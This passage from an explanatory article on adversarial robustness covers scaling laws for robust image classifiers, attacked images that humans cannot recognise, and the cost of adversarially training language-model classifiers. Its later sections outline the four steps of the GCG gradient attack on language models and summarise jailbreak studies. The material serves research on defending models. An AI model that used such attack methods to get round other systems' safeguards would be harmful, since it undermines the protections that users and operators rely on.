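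Very small networks may do even worse than this. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained small networks on large, high-quality datasets, the losses were higher than the formula predicted, a sign of underfitting. The researchers therefore fitted the formula without runs that had both fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million high-quality images. Including those runs hardly changed the constants, but the formula probably still underestimates the loss of the smallest networks.

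### A ceiling near 90%

The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, mixed with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. For this network size and training data, the formula predicts 73.7% under PGD, or roughly 72.7% under AutoAttack, about a point below the actual result. Real images helped but were not essential, since another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

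The table shows the accuracy under 40-step PGD that the same formula predicts with more compute. The predictions are calculated from the published constants and assume the best division of compute between network size and data.

| Training compute, in operations | Best generator, FID 1.65 | Perfect images, FID 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
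| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The record network used about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand times as much compute would add about six points of robust accuracy, and another thousandfold increase would add only two or three. Perfect images would help about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is 700 million times the compute of the record network. The fitted constants imply a network with about 3 trillion parameters, trained on 45 trillion images.

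They conclude that progress will require better training algorithms and architectures. Debenedetti and colleagues made the same objection in the title of a 2023 paper, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues describe that work as a smaller, roughly concurrent study whose predictions do not account for image quality.

The ceiling is much less certain than the slow growth. The formula predicts about 71% accuracy for the largest run used to fit it, so the 90% limit is a long extrapolation, as is the straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy. The more complicated version of the law has a limit of about 87%. The simplest version has no limit, because it assumes that loss keeps falling as a power of compute. At 10²⁵ operations, with images of FID 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy. The other two versions predict losses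 of 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79% accuracy, and in both, loss cannot fall below about 0.55.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images had no right answer. The budget of 8/255 is meant to leave the true label unchanged, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether it does. They showed three members of their research team the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Each person assigned every image to one of the ten classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and afterwards classified the original versions. GPT-4 classified the attacked images as a fourth participant.

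On average, the three people identified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals, so the attack made the images harder to recognise. If people would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 identified 44% of the difficult images correctly, which gives 85.31% under the same assumption.

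Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants identified it, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack had turned a horse into something that looked like a dog. In the rest, participants could not clearly see any object.

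Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain some of the network's errors, but not most. The network misclassified 1,902 attacked images that people could recognise, about 19% of the test set.

The close match between the predicted ceiling of 90% and the human figure of 90.46% is weaker evidence than it looks. Three people from one research group took part, and nobody checked how well they would do on the images the network got right. The human figure also depends on which network the attack targeted, since AutoAttack computed every perturbation to fool the WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that images made to attack robust networks fool people more easily than images made to attack ordinary networks. As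 networks improve, the attacks on them may produce more invalid images, and human accuracy on attacked images would then fall.

Removing a fixed list of invalid images would not fully repair the benchmark, because an attack on a different network may spoil different images. Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks that must keep the original object recognisable. Attacks used in training may spoil images too. In one of their examples, a ten-step training attack made a horse look like a mixture of a horse and a dog, but adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse.

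### The record since 2024

The network that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack in Bunzel's comparison is the record WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse added after training. For each feature inside the network, MeanSparse replaces values close to the feature's average with that average. This is meant to remove small variations that matter little for recognising the image but that an attacker can exploit.

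MeanSparse also zeroes the gradient through any feature within the range it replaces, because a small change in that feature has no effect on the output. An attacker can get around this with the kind of smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. RobustBench reports that Auto-PGD with such an approximation lowers the network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

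The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the adapted attack. The network it was built on has 42.66%. In both cases, the apparent improvement came from a weakness in the standard AutoAttack test.

AutoAttack is more reliable for networks whose only defence is adversarial training. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran a long series of additional attacks on a WideResNet-70-16 and lowered its accuracy only from 70.70% to 70.56%.

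In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse second because of its lower figure under the adapted attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, also ranks the WideResNet-94-16 first. However, Wu et al. (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% with a vision transformer trained on images from a diffusion model. That figure would have put it first on the leaderboard in April, but it was not among the top three.

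The transformer result suggests that the scaling law's constants do not apply to every kind of network. One of the vision transformers had a third as many parameters as the earlier record holder, WideResNet-70-16, but was more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law only to WideResNets, so a better architecture could reach a given accuracy with less compute, and its accuracy ceiling might also differ.

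Small differences between records should be interpreted carefully, because researchers do not always run the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks and uses 40 steps instead of 100, and reports that this makes its accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

### Results on ImageNet

Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the standard perturbation budget is half as large. In Bunzel's comparison, the 30 defended ImageNet networks average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the 98 CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49% and 53.44% at 8/255. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, many of them similar, so the attacker has more wrong answers to aim for.

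MeanSparse reported 59.64% robust accuracy for a large ImageNet network in 2024, compared with 59.56% for the previous record. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, that network had fallen to sixth place by June 2026. The improvements combine changes in architecture, training data and size, so we can't tell from them how much size contributes.

Bartoldson and colleagues did not fit a scaling law for ImageNet. They suggest using vision transformers to test whether parameters and images should still grow at about the same rate there. Generating enough images would be harder, since ImageNet photographs are much larger and more varied.

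### An iterative gradient attack on text

Language models can also act as classifiers, for example by labelling an email as spam or harmless. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can only replace, add or remove whole tokens. In a common version of the problem, the attacker leaves the original message unchanged and adds a short string, with a limit on the number of tokens in it.

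The standard gradient attack in this setting is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of added tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that represent those tokens. This gives an estimate of how much each possible replacement would help the attack.
3. Try a random selection of the most promising replacements on the actual model and keep the one that works best.
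4. Repeat from the new string for a fixed number of iterations.

Ten added tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ strings, far too many to search. But there are only 500,000 ways to replace a single token, and one gradient gives an estimate for all of them.

Like PGD, GCG recomputes the gradient after every move. The main difference is the third step. PGD can usually rely on the gradient because its steps are small, but replacing a token is a large jump, and a linear estimate may be badly wrong over that distance, as FGSM's can be with a large budget. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidates, then measures their real effect. It needs no projection because every candidate is already permitted text.

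### Language-model classifiers of different sizes

Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack and adversarially train classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text at every size. According to Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, they found that larger models learn robustness from fewer adversarial examples, and that attackers gain more from extra compute than defenders gain from using it for adversarial training.

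Canale used data published by Howe and colleagues to study how the compute needed for defence grows with model size, and registered the method before looking at the results. The main task was spam detection, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and two training runs at each size. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues had attacked 200 training examples with GCG and then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Canale measured the total compute, including the attacks, needed to bring the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack down to 10% or less while keeping the model within two points of its original clean accuracy.

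All 16 runs reached the target. The cost grew approximately as

cost ∝ N^0.60

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Leaving out one model size at a time gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute for their original training grows in proportion to N, with an exponent of 1. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, but by this estimate it needed only about 33 times as much compute for its defence. As a share of the original training compute, the cost of defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

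Larger models used relatively less compute because they needed fewer examples. The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, so the largest model needed about a twelfth as many as the smallest. Each example took more compute to process, so the total still rose. Under the image scaling law, a larger network also needs fewer images to reach the same loss. Doubling an image network from its compute-optimal size reduces the number of images it needs by about 45%, compared with a 25% reduction in examples from doubling the size of a Pythia spam classifier.

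The other tasks gave lower exponents, though with wide intervals. The last two tasks in the table are artificial ones.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

These exponents may be too low, because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, to keep the compute similar. The attack grew from 8 to 64 iterations during training, so the small models trained against weak attacks for many rounds. Canale points out that this probably raised the compute figures for small models and made the increase with size look smaller. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same recipe, the exponent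 was 0.25, but the interval, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

The exponent may also increase with model size N. On the spam task, allowing this increase fitted the data slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Extending the 0.60 estimate to models hundreds of times larger than 2.6 billion parameters would therefore be risky.

### Who gains when both sides spend more

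The fall in the relative compute needed for defence does not contradict Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain more from extra compute, because Canale kept the test attack at 128 iterations, whereas a real attacker can run it for longer. A model that limits a 128-iteration attack to 10% success may do worse against one with 1,000 iterations, and the defender would have to train it further to bring the success rate back down to 10%.

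Attacking a larger model takes more compute. Every GCG iteration runs the model many times, so the compute for a 128-iteration attack grows roughly in proportion to N, while the compute for the defence in Canale's spam analysis grew more slowly. But the defender trains the model in advance against whatever attacks seem likely, and the attacker can then concentrate on a single message. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on how many messages the attacker needs to get through as well as on the exponents.

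Studies of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, show no consistent effect of size either. Canale's survey includes one study that found larger models easier to jailbreak with long prompts full of examples, one that found models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, and one that found no relation to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models produce open-ended text and had different kinds of safety training, so the results for Pythia classifiers may not carry over to them.

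In Canale's analysis, the choice of training attack mattered more than model size. Howe and colleagues had also trained models against a weaker attack that tries random tokens without using gradients. None of these models reached the 10% target against GCG on any of the four tasks, at any model size or amount of compute tested. GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%. Training on the weaker attack may have given some protection, whereas FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave networks none against PGD.
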